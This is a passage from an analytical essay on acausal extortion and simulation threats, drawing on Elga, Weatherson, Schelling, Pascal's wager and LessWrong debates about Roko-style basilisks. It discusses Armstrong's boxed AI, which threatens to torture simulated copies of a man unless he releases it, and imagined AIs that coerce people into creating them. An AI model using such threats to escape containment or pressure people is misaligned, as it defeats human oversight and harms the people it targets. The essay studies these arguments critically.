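Weatherson answers the coma argument by arguing that new evidence can make a definite probability indefinite. For example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses, so her credence that the die landed on two is one in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if the second horse won. She has no definite probability for that horse winning, so she no longer has one for the die landing on two. In the same way, when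 Al wakes in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he had no definite credence about who he was, he no longer has one about the coin.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that Elga's argument is circular, because his analysis of the third thought experiment relies on an assertion that only the indifference principle could justify. Elga's conclusion may still be true, and it is hard to see why Dr. Evil should favour one identity over the other. But these objections leave Elga's exact figure of one half without the proof he offered.

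The range of Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup determines how much the lack of an exact figure helps him. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is better at every value in the range as long as torture would be more than four times as bad as losing the plan. If it runs from 0 to 1, no penalty is severe enough to make surrendering better at every value, because at 0 he is certainly the original (own illustration, with one duplicate and the same assumptions as before). Weatherson's view can therefore leave a target without a clear reason to give in, but it doesn't give the target a clear reason to refuse.

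### The boxed AI

In a thought experiment, Stuart Armstrong gave the threat a different setting. An AI confined to a computer talks to a man called Dave through a text terminal. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. The copies will start in the situation he was in five minutes ago and live through the same conversation. The AI will torture them only if they decide not to release it. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer. Armstrong adds that Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

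If there are three million copies of Dave, Elga's principle gives him about a one in three million chance of being the original (this report's example). Many LessWrong users answered that they would switch the AI off. Others doubted that it could learn enough about Dave through a text terminal to copy him.

One user argued that Dave must be the original, because the AI had only just made the threat and no copies could exist yet. This argument fails as it stands, since the copies would reason the same way and be wrong. But the timing does matter, because the AI says it will create the copies if Dave refuses. If the original Dave lets it out, he is the only one who ever has this conversation. Dave's credence that he is a copy should therefore depend on how likely he thinks the original is to refuse. Dr. Evil doesn't face this complication, because Dup exists whatever Dr. Evil does. The AI could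 remove it by predicting Dave's answer and running the copies beforehand, as another user suggested.

People have also proposed using simulations to persuade an AI to spare humanity after it has taken over the world. The post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, on the SL4 message board in 2007. The proposal later appeared in the book *Superintelligence* as "Anthropic Capture".

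### Without a message

Dr. Evil and Dave both hear about the threat from the threatener, but a distant agent can't communicate with its target. A LessWrong user who was sceptical of acausal extortion devised an example to show how much this matters. TOM is an AI on Earth. Elsewhere in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT has created a trillion simulations of TOM. The two have never had any contact, but TOM has somehow come to suspect that EGBERT exists. TOM reasons that the simulations outnumber the original by a trillion to one, so it is probably a simulation and at EGBERT's mercy.

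Dr. Evil learned from the Force's message that he had a duplicate in the same state of mind, and what would bring on the torture. He could be certain of this because the Force never lies. TOM has no such message and has to work everything out alone. If TOM knew that its world contained EGBERT and the trillion simulations, then by Elga's principle it should be almost certain that it was a simulation. But the principle compares only predicaments within one world, so it doesn't help TOM judge whether its world contains an EGBERT at all.

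Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving experiences from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He has good reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains because he can see the vats and read the label, whereas TOM has seen nothing comparable.

The sceptical user accepted that TOM should take the simulations into account if they really do outnumber the original, but objected to the earlier steps. The user asked how TOM could know that EGBERT exists, or what EGBERT wants, when an exact copy can receive no hints that the original doesn't. The user also asked why TOM should pay attention to this simulator and ignore its possible rivals.

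Yudkowsky takes the possibility more seriously in his 2016 article, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. He describes a distant superintelligence that simulates many copies of AIs like the one on Earth, so that the local AI cannot tell whether it is one of them. Suppose the AI's goals refer to whatever causes the keystrokes it detects, which its designers assume will be its programmers. If the AI comes to think it is probably in a simulation, its goals may then refer to the simulator instead. This danger doesn't require the simulator to punish the AI. Yudkowsky advises designers to avoid putting an AI in this position if they possibly can.

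EGBERT also has to accurately copy something it has never observed. It might be able to copy a short computer program just by trying many programs, but a person is far more complicated. sisyphus's alien was supposed to find its target by simulating other branches of the multiverse. One reply was that reading the details of a person's experience from another branch would take more computation than physics allows. An alien might avoid this by simulating a world from its beginning. It would then need to know that one of the people in its simulation matched a real person elsewhere, or to simulate so many people that a match was likely.

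### Fear of being a copy and concern for the copies

Brown might comply because he is afraid of being a copy, or because he thinks he is the original and wants to spare the copies. These motives work differently, but discussions of acausal extortion often conflate them.

Dr. Evil does not care about duplicates, so he acts only out of fear for himself. Acting on that fear does not require a logical decision theory. If he is Dup, surrendering causes the Force to treat him well, so a follower of causal decision theory would also have a reason to surrender. The same is true of a copy that EGBERT is watching. The distant agent can physically affect a copy, even though the influence between the agent and the original is acausal.

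Concern for the copies is harder to turn into a reason to comply. Suppose Brown is certain that he is the original. Green's treatment of each copy depends on what that copy does, and Brown's actions have no physical effect on it. If he follows causal decision theory, he can pity the copies without having any reason to comply. Logical decision theory does give him a reason, because if he complies, the copies also comply and are spared. Dave's position is different because the AI will create the copies only if he refuses. Refusing would cause their suffering, so his concern for them would give him a causal reason to comply.

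The number of copies also affects the two motives differently. If Brown is certain that Green exists, going from a thousand copies to a million raises his credence in being a copy only from 0.999 to 0.999999, so his fear barely changes even though there are a thousand times as many potential victims (own illustration, using Elga's principle).

Both motives depend on simulated people being able to suffer. If Brown is sure that no simulation can be conscious, he has no reason to worry about the copies, and his own experience shows that he isn't one of them. If he is unsure, he should give both motives less weight.

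*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that threats against simulated beings would not work on most people. It imagines somebody telling the president of the United States that an astronomical number of simulated beings will suffer unless he obeys, and the president deciding that the speaker is crazy and getting back to work. The post also argues that anyone willing to make such a threat could more easily threaten the target in other ways, such as by targeting their family or career.

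The post's evidence is an imagined reaction rather than a survey, but its prediction is very plausible. The prediction mostly concerns the second motive, because the president isn't asked to consider whether he is one of the simulated beings. He might well dismiss that possibility too. A distant agent can't reach anybody's family or career, so the existence of easier threats wouldn't stop it from using this one. It would still gain less from the threat because most people are reluctant to take simulated victims seriously.

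### Whether enough copies outweigh any improbability

sisyphus argued that a very large number of copies could make up for a very unlikely threatener. To test this, suppose that with probability *p* there is a simulator who makes *N* copies of Brown, and that otherwise there is only the original. How likely should Brown think it that he is a copy?

One approach weights each possible world by its number of observers, counting only those in Brown's state of mind. The copies get a total weight of *pN*. The original exists in either case and gets a weight of 1. Brown's credence in being a copy is therefore

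*pN*/(1 + *pN*)

The other approach leaves the probability of each world as it was. Brown first gives the simulator's world a credence of *p* and then divides that equally among the *N* copies and the original. His credence in being a copy is

*pN*/(*N* + 1)

Suppose that *p* is one in a million and *N* is a trillion. On the first formula, Brown's credence that he is a copy should be 0.999999. On the second, it should be about one in a million, and it can never exceed *p* however many copies there are. If every simulator of this kind punishes as in the earlier example, with a penalty of 10,000 and a 0.9 difference in the chance of punishment, the threat's leverage is almost 9,000 on the first formula and 0.009 on the second. Brown loses 5 by complying, so he should comply on the first formula but not on the second (own illustration).

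The first formula follows from the self-indication assumption. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) defines this as the assumption that an observer should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers who, for all they know, might exist. The paper explains its appeal with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty on Monday if it lands heads, or on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. If the coin lands heads in half of a set of parallel universes and tails in the other half, a third of all her awakenings are in the heads universes, so her credence in heads should be one third.

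The rival is the self-sampling assumption, which *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this assumption, an observer should reason as if randomly chosen from a "reference class", which in practice means all relevantly similar observers who actually exist. The paper recommends the assumption to connect a theory about where observers are with a prediction about what they will see. It leads to the second formula if Brown's reference class contains only people in exactly his state of mind. Everyone in the class then has his experiences whether or not there is a simulator, so having them is no evidence for one.

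Supporters of self-indication can point out that it blocks the Doomsday Argument, on which being born early in human history is evidence that humanity will end soon. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, which is critical of self-indication, explains the argument with an urn. Drawing a ball numbered 7 strongly suggests that the urn holds ten balls rather than many more. If the alternative is a thousand balls and the two urns were equally likely at first, the odds after the draw are 100 to 1 in favour of ten. Self-indication would start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a future with a hundred times as many people, so the two effects would cancel (own illustration).

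The assumption makes a hypothesis more credible just because it includes more observers. If somebody tells Brown about a simulator with a trillion copies of him, without giving any evidence, the assumption implies that he should become nearly certain he is a copy, unless he began by thinking the story extraordinarily unlikely. Many people would treat this as a reason to reject the assumption.

Self-sampling has its own difficulty, because there is no agreed account of who counts as an observer. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* calls this the reference class problem. The second formula assumes a very narrow reference class. Suppose Brown's class also includes 100 billion other people, who exist whether or not there is a simulator. Only one observer in 100 billion has his experiences if there is no simulator, compared with about ten in eleven if there is one. His experiences are then very strong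 evidence for the simulator, and they raise his credence in being a copy to about 0.99999 (own illustration, with *p* and *N* as before). Rejecting self-indication is therefore not enough to keep his credence low.

Even the first formula doesn't guarantee that enough copies will outweigh any improbability, because *p* depends on *N*. A simulator who makes a trillion copies is presumably less likely than one who makes a thousand, if only because running copies takes resources. If each tenfold increase in copies makes the simulator a tenth as likely, *pN* stays the same and the additional copies make no difference. sisyphus's argument works only if Brown weights worlds by their observers or uses a broad reference class. It also requires the probability to fall more slowly than the number of copies grows, which nobody has shown.

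### Many worlds and measure

sisyphus's other answer to the improbability was that, on the many-worlds interpretation, such an alien is certain to exist on some branch. It seems to follow that *p* is 1.

But the same reasoning applies to everything else that could happen. If a lottery draws its numbers using a quantum process, each ticket wins on some branch. Buying a ticket is still a bad investment, because the branches where it wins have a tiny share of the total measure, the weight that quantum mechanics gives to each branch. A moderator made this point in reply to sisyphus, advising people to weight what happens to their various selves by measure.

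Brown therefore needs the measure of the branches that contain such an alien, and many-worlds does not make that measure large. He can call it *m* and substitute it for *p*. The certainty that the alien exists somewhere then does not affect the result of either formula.

sisyphus's point about the number of copies has more force here, because many-worlds makes weighting by observers more natural. *How to Select Observers* (2020) derives such a weighting from the self-sampling assumption, using prisoners in cellblocks of two sizes. If the two sizes are equally probable and the large cellblocks have ten times as many prisoners, a prisoner is ten times as likely to be in a large one. This is just ordinary counting if cellblocks of both sizes exist, and on the many-worlds interpretation, branches with and without the alien both exist. Brown could still insist on giving each branch its measure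 first and dividing that among the people in it, which leads back to the second formula. In either case he would need an estimate of *m*, and nobody has one.

Modal realism is the view that every possible world is real, including worlds with different laws of physics. If it is true, there are even more threateners, but also every possible being who would reward Brown for refusing or ignore him. Modal realism has no equivalent of the measure that quantum mechanics provides, so with infinitely many beings of each kind, there may be no definite answer to which kind is more common.

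Weatherson gives an example of what can go wrong. Dr. Evil has made infinitely many immortal duplicates of Morgan and written a serial number on each one's left leg, in ink she cannot see. Every fifty years he wipes their memories, and he records the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan wonders whether her left-leg number is at least as large as her right-leg number. If the left-leg number is 57, there are 58 right-leg numbers that make this true and infinitely many that make it false, so on Elga's principle the probability is 0. The same goes for any other left-leg number. But if she starts with the right-leg number and supposes it is 68, only 68 left-leg numbers make it false and infinitely many make it true, so the probability is 1.

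Morgan can avoid the contradiction by rejecting the rule that if a probability is the same for every possible left number, it must also be her overall probability. Some mathematicians accept limits on this rule, and Weatherson concedes that his case against Elga's principle is not conclusive. But he finds the rule more plausible than the principle.

The problem can arise even when the number of duplicates is almost certainly finite. In another of Weatherson's stories, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him and makes two duplicates, who hear the same story. He rolls again and either tortures both duplicates or makes two more of each, and so on until he has tortured somebody. Odysseus, who may be one of the duplicates, puts his chance of torture at one in six, because it depends on the next roll. But if he counts everyone who will ever hear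 the story, more than half are tortured however the rolls turn out: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on. Counting copies therefore doesn't settle his risk of torture, even though he knows exactly how Dr. Evil makes them, and a target who believes only that every possible simulator exists knows much less.

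## How the target could know what is demanded

Even if Brown knew exactly how many copies of him a distant agent had made, he would still have to work out what it wanted him to do. The commenter replied to sisyphus that an agent cannot coerce people into doing what it wants unless they know what that is. This is the strongest objection to treating the content of a threat as irrelevant.

### Threatening someone who cannot tell what to do

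In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling contrasts using brute force to overcome a person's strength with threatening pain to shape their motives. Thieves can break into Brown's garage and drive off in his car without him knowing what they want, but if they threaten to hurt him unless he hands over the keys, he has to know that they want the keys.

Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can't work on somebody who can't hear it, understand it or control himself. His example is Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s. British and American diplomats warned him about the damage he might do to his country, but Schelling reports that they were apparently unsure whether he understood them. The portrait is condescending, and Mossadegh may have understood and refused, but the general point doesn't depend on him.

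The earlier condition for complying applies only if Brown knows which act counts as compliance. Suppose he thinks a particular act has probability *k* of being the one the agent wants, and that the agent would treat a wrong guess the same as doing nothing. The leverage on that act is *kp*(*q* − *r*)*L*. With the earlier figures this is 9*k*, and the act itself makes him worse off by 5, so he should do it only if he is more than 56 percent sure it is the right one. If a thousand acts are equally likely to be the one demanded, the leverage on each is 0.009 (own illustration).

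A penalty a thousand times worse would bring the leverage back up to 9, but for all thousand acts equally. Brown would have a reason to do one of them, but no reason to pick the one the agent wants. If every target chose an act at random, only one in a thousand would comply. With *G* at 50, *K* at 10 and a 0.9 chance of punishment for those who don't comply, the threatener would gain 0.05 per target and lose about 9 by punishing (own illustration, assuming that nobody would have done the act unprompted).

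The commenter considered the threat from the threatener's side. An agent that wants to promote its values in a world it can't reach has to find people there who have thought of the threat to their copies and have also imagined the agent in enough detail to know its values. The person sisyphus imagines has thought of the threat but hasn't imagined the agent in that much detail.

sisyphus suggested that the alien might want something as odd as a front door left open on a Wednesday night, or a straw flushed down the toilet at 3 am, if this set off a chain of events that ended up serving its purposes. An agent with enough computing power might be able to find such an act. Brown couldn't, and if the idea of leaving his door open did occur to him, he would have no reason to prefer Wednesday to Thursday. Whatever tells the target what to do is therefore as much a part of the threat mechanism as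 the penalty is.

### Why the copy hears nothing either

In the discussion of TOM and EGBERT, one LessWrong user suggested that TOM could pick up on hints, as people do when someone doesn't say plainly what he wants. The user added that nobody should try this, and mentioned that many cultures have stories warning against bargains with demons.

The sceptic who invented TOM replied that there could be no hints. The original TOM is on Earth, where no signal from EGBERT can arrive. The simulated TOMs must have exactly the same experiences as the original, because the threat relies on TOM being unable to tell whether it is one of them. A simulation that received a message about the demand would have an experience the original lacks, so the simulations can't receive messages either.

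If a TOM receives real hints, it can conclude that it is in a simulation and at the mercy of whoever is running it. It then faces an ordinary threat from somebody who can communicate with it. EGBERT could make such a threat, but would gain little if it wanted to change what happens on Earth, because the TOM on Earth would receive no hints and carry on as before, even if the simulated TOM obeyed.

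This argument about messages seems sound, although a person on Earth can experience something that looks like a message. For example, sisyphus did when the commenter posted the parody written as if from the simulators. Any accurate simulation of sisyphus would have had to include the parody, so reading it didn't prove that sisyphus was in a simulation. It was far more likely that somebody on the internet had written it. The sceptic allowed for such cases by specifying that the recipient must not be just imagining the hints.

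A copy also has the same memories as the original, has read the same books, and reasons in the same way. If any of this already points to a particular demand, both can work it out without a message from the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the player knows which choice the predictor rewards because the puzzle's rules specify it. Brown has no such rules, but people who take acausal extortion seriously have proposed several possible substitutes.

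### "Bring me into existence"

Readers of Roko's post could infer the demand from the AI's wish to exist. In 2026 a LessWrong user asked for one reasonably clear reason not to worry about a similar AI. The user imagined an AI that lacked the benevolence of Roko's and simply wanted to exist in as many possible worlds as it could, which seemed a predictable goal for an AI.

Not every distant agent can make this kind of demand, because one that already exists in another branch doesn't need Brown to create it. It might want him to build a second agent with the same values, as sisyphus's alien might, but he would then have to know those values.

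If the threat comes from a future AI on Earth, Brown has to know which AI he is supposed to help. Another user, who took the opposing side for most of the 2026 debate, pointed out that there are many possible future AIs and that making one more likely makes another less likely. The worried user answered that a slightly altered AI would probably regard itself as the same being, as a person does after losing one brain cell. The opponent replied that an AI would have no reason to threaten people who could alter it only slightly. The worried user thought it would have a reason, because it would care about even a tiny change in its chance of controlling a universe.

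The worried user could be right that a very small influence is enough to make a person worth threatening. If an AI valued existing a trillion times as much as not having to carry out one punishment, raising its chance of existing by one in a billion would be worth a thousand punishments (own illustration). But the opponent noted that the same holds for whichever AI would have existed instead, so the person would still have to know which AI to help.

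Knowing that an AI wants to exist doesn't settle what Brown should do, either. Roko's AI wanted people to spend their money on reducing threats to humanity's survival. A longer post that the worried user published in April 2026 concluded that the AI without the benevolence would want people to speed up AI development. A third AI might come to exist only through slow and careful research, and would want people to slow development down. All three want to exist, and Brown can't choose between their demands without knowing what each AI is like and how it would come about.

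The opponent asked what actions the AI would want people to take. The worried user answered that it would want whatever made it more likely to exist, and declined to be more specific. Somebody who believes the subject is dangerous has an obvious reason to say little, but nobody could follow that answer as an instruction. Alice was in a much better position because she could read in Bob's program that he wanted a large sum of money.

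### Goals that most agents share

sisyphus expected instrumental convergence, as AI researchers call the overlap in the means that different agents want, to make some demands likelier than others. Almost anything an agent might want to achieve is easier with more resources and harder if the agent has ceased to exist. Even the opponent in the 2026 debate accepted that a superintelligence would probably want matter and energy.

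This is a reasonable basis for predicting what an agent will do for itself, but it is much less helpful for predicting what the agent will demand from Brown. Suppose two farmers on the same river both want more water. They are rivals because each wants the water for his own field, and neither would demand that it go to just any farmer. A visitor who knows only that both want more water can't tell which field to send it to.

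The problem is worse if the agent is in another branch, because it cannot use the matter and energy in Brown's world. It can care about what happens there only as an end in itself, so its demand must come from its final aims. Agents of this kind are not expected to share those aims.

The worried user suggested that AIs without human values might agree on a common policy towards humans because all of them, however different their aims, would accept some human suffering in exchange for existing in more worlds. The opponent objected that these AIs would probably differ from each other as much as they differed from an AI with human values. Some might have directly opposed aims, and some might care about the welfare of all beings. In the April post, the worried user argued that agents capable of competing acausally should also be able to cooperate, since they would gain more by cooperating.

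The agents might form a coalition, but a coalition has no more means of contacting Brown than a single agent has, so he would have to work out what its members had agreed to demand. If they had agreed to demand whatever made each of them more likely to exist, he would still have to work out which one to help.

### Demands that stand out

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out. Schelling introduced these "focal points", also called Schelling points, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* describes a game in which two people can each choose any positive integer and are rewarded if their choices match. They typically choose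 1. Schelling attributed such successes to shared frames of reference, including social conventions.

Grand Central is an obvious choice only to people who know something about New York. The number 1 is more promising for players in different worlds who have been told to choose an integer, since anyone who counts would presumably recognise the smallest positive one. Brown has no such instruction, and would have to recognise an act that stands out among everything he could possibly do. Nobody has named an act that would be as obvious to an alien as the number 1.

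Schelling's students also knew that a stranger was looking for them and that both would gain from meeting. Brown doesn't know that the other party exists, and their interests partly conflict. If the demand is obscure enough, an agent that wants compliance has no reason to threaten him.

The worried user argued that Roko's original scenario was more "Schelling-ish" than its rivals because many more people had thought about it. The opponent replied that what stands out to largely clueless humans has very little effect on which AI will exist, and that people have practically no idea what would stand out to superintelligences. The worried user accepted the first point but thought salience might still affect what the AI chose to do.

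The worried user is right that a threatener able to simulate Brown could find out which demand would occur to him and adopt it, so the same things would not have to be obvious to both of them. But it would adopt that demand only if it gained from his compliance. If the demand that occurs to Brown is to help build an AI, an alien that cares only about damming rivers has no use for it. Salience could help a threatener choose between demands that would serve it about equally well. Brown could rely on salience only if he had some independent reason to think that the agent wanted the obvious thing.

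The target can't identify a specific demand from Roko's story either, even though the story is famous. People who remember it as a story about an AI that wants to exist may disagree about whether the AI wants donations, faster research or something else.

### Simplicity and the chess analogy

The worried user also argued that a simple basilisk is more likely than one that punishes people for obeying the simple one, because the second is more complicated to describe. The user applied the same reasoning to agents' aims in general. For example, an AI might want to fill the universe with spherical water planets, but an AI with exactly the opposite preferences would probably be much more complicated, and so less likely to exist.

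This is a fair reply to somebody who invents a mirror image to balance the original. It is weaker against the rival the opponent described. In that example, two possible AIs both want to exist and hate each other, and the second punishes anyone who helped the first. The second AI's motive is as simple as the first's, and it has an ordinary reason to discourage people from helping its competitor. The worried user's reply that fewer people had heard of this rival is an argument from salience.

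Another participant in the debate observed that very similar stories about imaginary gods can lead to very different, or even opposite, recommendations. Changing one detail of an agent's history or aims may reverse what it wants from Brown without making the agent any more complicated. Brown could use simplicity to decide what to do only if the simplest agents wanted the same thing from him, and if he knew how to measure simplicity in a way that reflected which agents exist.

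The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes, uses simplicity differently. Critch accepts that distant civilisations might deal with each other acausally, but thinks it would be inefficient for them to guess at the tastes of one partner, such as a civilisation that values paperclips, because some concepts are about as simple as paperclips and much more widely valued. He recommends asking what distant agents in general would find agreeable, because whatever is common among them would stand out as a norm. He expects that humans already endorse many of the resulting norms.

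If Critch is right, Brown could know something about what distant agents want without hearing from them. That knowledge would mostly give him a reason to behave decently, which would not get an extorter with unusual aims what it wanted. Raemon finds the argument useful but describes the topic as unsettled.

The opponent in the 2026 debate thought that people knew too little about superintelligences to make any of these guesses with confidence. The worried user replied that nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a program that plays chess far better than any human, but people can still tell that it is less likely to sacrifice its queen than a pawn, all else being equal. The opponent answered that people have a good theory of chess and a lot of experience with it, but nothing comparable for acausal trade. The worried user said the experience wasn't necessary, because the rules of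 chess are simple and enough to show that a queen is usually worth more than a pawn.

The analogy shows that a person can know something without knowing the details. But the rules of chess include the aim of the game. In one variant, players try to lose all their pieces, so a program might try to give its queen away. Someone who knew how the pieces moved but not which game the program was playing could not make the prediction about the queen. Brown can't start by assuming the other player's aim, because that is what he is trying to discover.

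The prediction about the queen is also only a tendency, and it does little to help someone name Stockfish's next move. Brown has to choose an act, so he needs a prediction as specific as that. The worried user had conceded a similar point about AIs, saying that an AI might well spread through the universe and fill it with something, but that any particular guess about what that would be was very unlikely to be right.

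The opponent eventually asked whether people were too ignorant to be confident about what future extorters would want. The worried user said yes, but denied that the probabilities of opposite demands cancel out. They still disagreed about whether one guess was more likely than its opposite, and even a small difference in probability could matter if the penalty is large enough.

### What each side has to know about the other

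Green's threat in favour of the dam had the same force as another agent's threat against it only if Brown knew both demands. If he could work out what Green wanted but not what the other agent wanted, only Green would have leverage, even if the other agent were just as powerful and cared just as much about the river. The choice of demand is arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Either side will do, as long as drivers know which one it is and can rely on other drivers knowing it too.

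Green also needs to know that Brown knows she wants the dam. If she thinks he hasn't worked this out, she expects no additional contribution from him and gains nothing by a policy of punishing him for withholding it. Brown can follow this reasoning, so he has to consider whether she would expect him to know.

*Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) quotes Schelling's example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. They will probably meet again if there is a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. The husband's favourite place won't work, even if his wife guesses it, unless he expects her to. A kidnapper can create this mutual knowledge with one telephone call, because the family hears the demand and he knows they have heard it.

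A distant agent and its target would have to do all this by reasoning, with room for doubt at each stage. Suppose Brown thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he has identified the demand and, if he has, a 10 percent chance that the agent expects him to have done so. If the agent punishes only people it expects to know the demand, the leverage falls from 9 to 0.09, while Brown would still lose 5 by complying (own illustration).

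## When opposite demands cancel

A target who has worked out one agent's demand still has to allow for other agents who want the opposite. The reply that these demands cancel out, which sisyphus considered and found inadequate, comes from the debate about Pascal's wager. Philosophers in that debate have already done the calculations for gods rather than extorters.

### Pascal's wager and the other gods

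Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they cannot tell whether God exists. In the usual version of his argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, salvation has infinite value and every other outcome has finite value. If God exists with probability *p*, the expected value of believing is *p* times infinity plus something finite, which is infinite for any ordinary *p* above zero. The expected value of not believing is finite. So even someone who thinks God's existence extremely unlikely should try to believe.

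Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". A god might save only Muslims, so Islam would also have infinite expected value and the argument would give no reason to prefer either religion. J. L. Mackie later added Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin to the groups a god might favor, and James Cargile pointed out that for every real number *x* there could be a god who likes contemplating *x* more than doing anything else.

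None of these gods offers the unbeliever an infinite reward. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan explains why a generous god who saves everybody doesn't help much either. The unbeliever would then have some chance of an infinite reward, but a Christian would have that chance plus the chance that Christianity is true. So the unbeliever needs a god who saves only sceptics.

Mackie and Michael Martin both suggested a god who rewards people who humbly remain sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* calls it the Professor's God. Unbelievers only have to admit that this god might exist for their expected value to become infinite too.

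### How much likelier one god has to be

Duncan calls the objection "ambitious" if it claims to defeat the wager whenever the sceptics' god has any probability above zero. He thinks this version fails, and explains why with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, all black except one white. The SAFE BET ticket wins if somebody draws a black marble, and the LONG SHOT ticket wins if they draw the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, SAFE BET is obviously better. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd to treat them as equally good. Any theory that avoids this absurdity must also consider whether the Christian god is likelier than the sceptics' god.

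Duncan's own remedy is to replace infinity with a finite number *H*, chosen to be large enough to swamp all worldly considerations. Let *p*<sub>C</sub> be the probability of the god who saves Christians and *p*<sub>S</sub> that of the god who saves sceptics. The value of each choice is then

believing: *p*<sub>C</sub>*H* + *b*

not believing: *p*<sub>S</sub>*H* + *n*

Here *b* and *n* collect the finite payoffs in all the cases where the person misses out on salvation, each weighted by its probability. Believing is better if *p*<sub>C</sub>*H* + *b* is greater than *p*<sub>S</sub>*H* + *n*. Rearranging gives

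*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub> > (*n* − *b*)/*H*

Believing is therefore the better choice only if the difference between the probabilities exceeds a finite quantity divided by *H*, the size of the reward. If life without religion is 10 units better on average and *H* is a trillion, the probability of the Christian god, *p*<sub>C</sub>, has to exceed *p*<sub>S</sub> by just over 1 in 100 billion (own illustration). This threshold shrinks towards zero as *H* grows, so for practical purposes believing is better whenever *p*<sub>C</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>S</sub>.

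Duncan's "modest" version of the objection claims only that nobody can establish that *p*<sub>C</sub> is greater. The Christian god has the support of scripture, which Duncan considers extremely weak evidence at best. The sceptics' god has a moral advantage, because Pascal's argument is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God. A perfect being who withheld that evidence and then rewarded people for believing anyway is even harder to believe in than one who rewarded them for not believing. Duncan gives each god a probability of a small fraction of 1 percent at most, and doubts that anybody can tell whether one is 0.001 percent more likely than the other. He concludes that the wager recommends neither belief nor unbelief.

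Duncan acknowledges that someone who trusts the New Testament more than he does will not accept this. But his derivation doesn't depend on his view of scripture, and it applies to threats almost unchanged.

### Two threats at once

Suppose Brown must vote for or against the dam. Agent A punishes people who vote against it, and agent B punishes people who vote for it. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be Brown's probability that A exists and will punish him if, and only if, he votes against the dam, and let *L*<sub>A</sub> be what the punishment would cost him. Define *p*<sub>B</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> in the same way for B. Voting against the dam has an expected loss of *p*<sub>A</sub>*L*<sub>A</sub>, and voting for it has one of *p*<sub>B</sub>*L*<sub>B</sub>. Leaving aside Brown's own preference, voting for the dam is better by

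*p*<sub>A</sub>*L*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>*L*<sub>B</sub>

The threats cancel only if the two products of probability and penalty are equal. A rival that is just as likely as A doesn't cancel A's threat if its penalty is milder. B can be half as likely as A and still cancel A's threat if B's penalty is twice as bad.

If the penalties are moderate, the opposing threats only need to match roughly. Suppose both penalties are 10,000, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.0009, *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.0005, and Brown's preference for voting against the dam has a strength of 5. A's threat alone has a leverage of 9, which is enough to change his vote. B's threat reduces this to 4, which is below 5, so he can vote as he likes (own illustration).

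Enormous penalties remove this tolerance. Suppose both penalties are a trillion, and Brown gives A a probability of 1.001 in a million and B a probability of 1.000 in a million. Multiplying penalty by probability gives 1,001,000 for A and 1,000,000 for B. B cancels 99.9 percent of A's threat, but the remaining leverage of 1,000 is still 200 times Brown's preference. His preference would decide the matter only if the two probabilities differed by less than 5 in a trillion (own illustration). Threats of this kind usually involve enormous penalties, so dismissing them on the grounds that another agent could always want the opposite assumes that the two probabilities match very closely.

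The extorter has the same difficulty. If Brown has overestimated *p*<sub>A</sub> by 0.2%, the true figure is about 0.999 in a million, and voting against the dam is better by a margin of about 1,000. The figures give him a strong reason to obey A only if he can trust them to the third decimal place.

Brown may also have more than two options. In the earlier example, he could give 5 to the campaign for the dam, give 5 to the campaign against it, or keep his money. Suppose A and B each punish everyone who hasn't given to their own side, and each threat has a leverage of 9. If Brown gives to either campaign, he loses 5 and still faces the other agent's threat, so his expected loss is 14. If he keeps his money, he faces both threats and his expected loss is 18. The threats therefore give him a reason to donate, but no reason to prefer one campaign over the other.

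Brown is now like the unbeliever who has to consider both a Christian god and a Muslim god. Keeping his money becomes the best choice only if he also has to consider a third agent who punishes people for giving to either side and whose threat has a leverage of more than 4 (own illustration). Anyone who hopes that opposite demands cancel has to check every option, including doing nothing.

Some of Pascal's defenders concede that the wager gives no reason to prefer one religion to another, but think it still gives a reason to have one. By the same reasoning, Brown should give to some campaign. But if half of all targets gave to each side, their contributions would offset each other, and neither A nor B would be any closer to getting what it wants on the dam.

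### Reasons for treating the demands as equally likely

Opposite demands from distant agents are unlikely to balance exactly, even when there are very many agents. If a million agents each choose a side by tossing a coin, one side will typically end up ahead by roughly a thousand. With more agents, each side's share gets closer to half, but the gap in absolute numbers tends to grow.

This imbalance matters to Brown only if he has some idea which side is ahead. Leverage depends on his probabilities, and if he knows only that the agents chose by tossing coins, his expected losses on the two sides are exactly equal. Exact cancellation is therefore less far-fetched than the trillion-unit example suggests. It requires only that Brown have no reason at all to favour one side, even if the agents themselves are unevenly divided.

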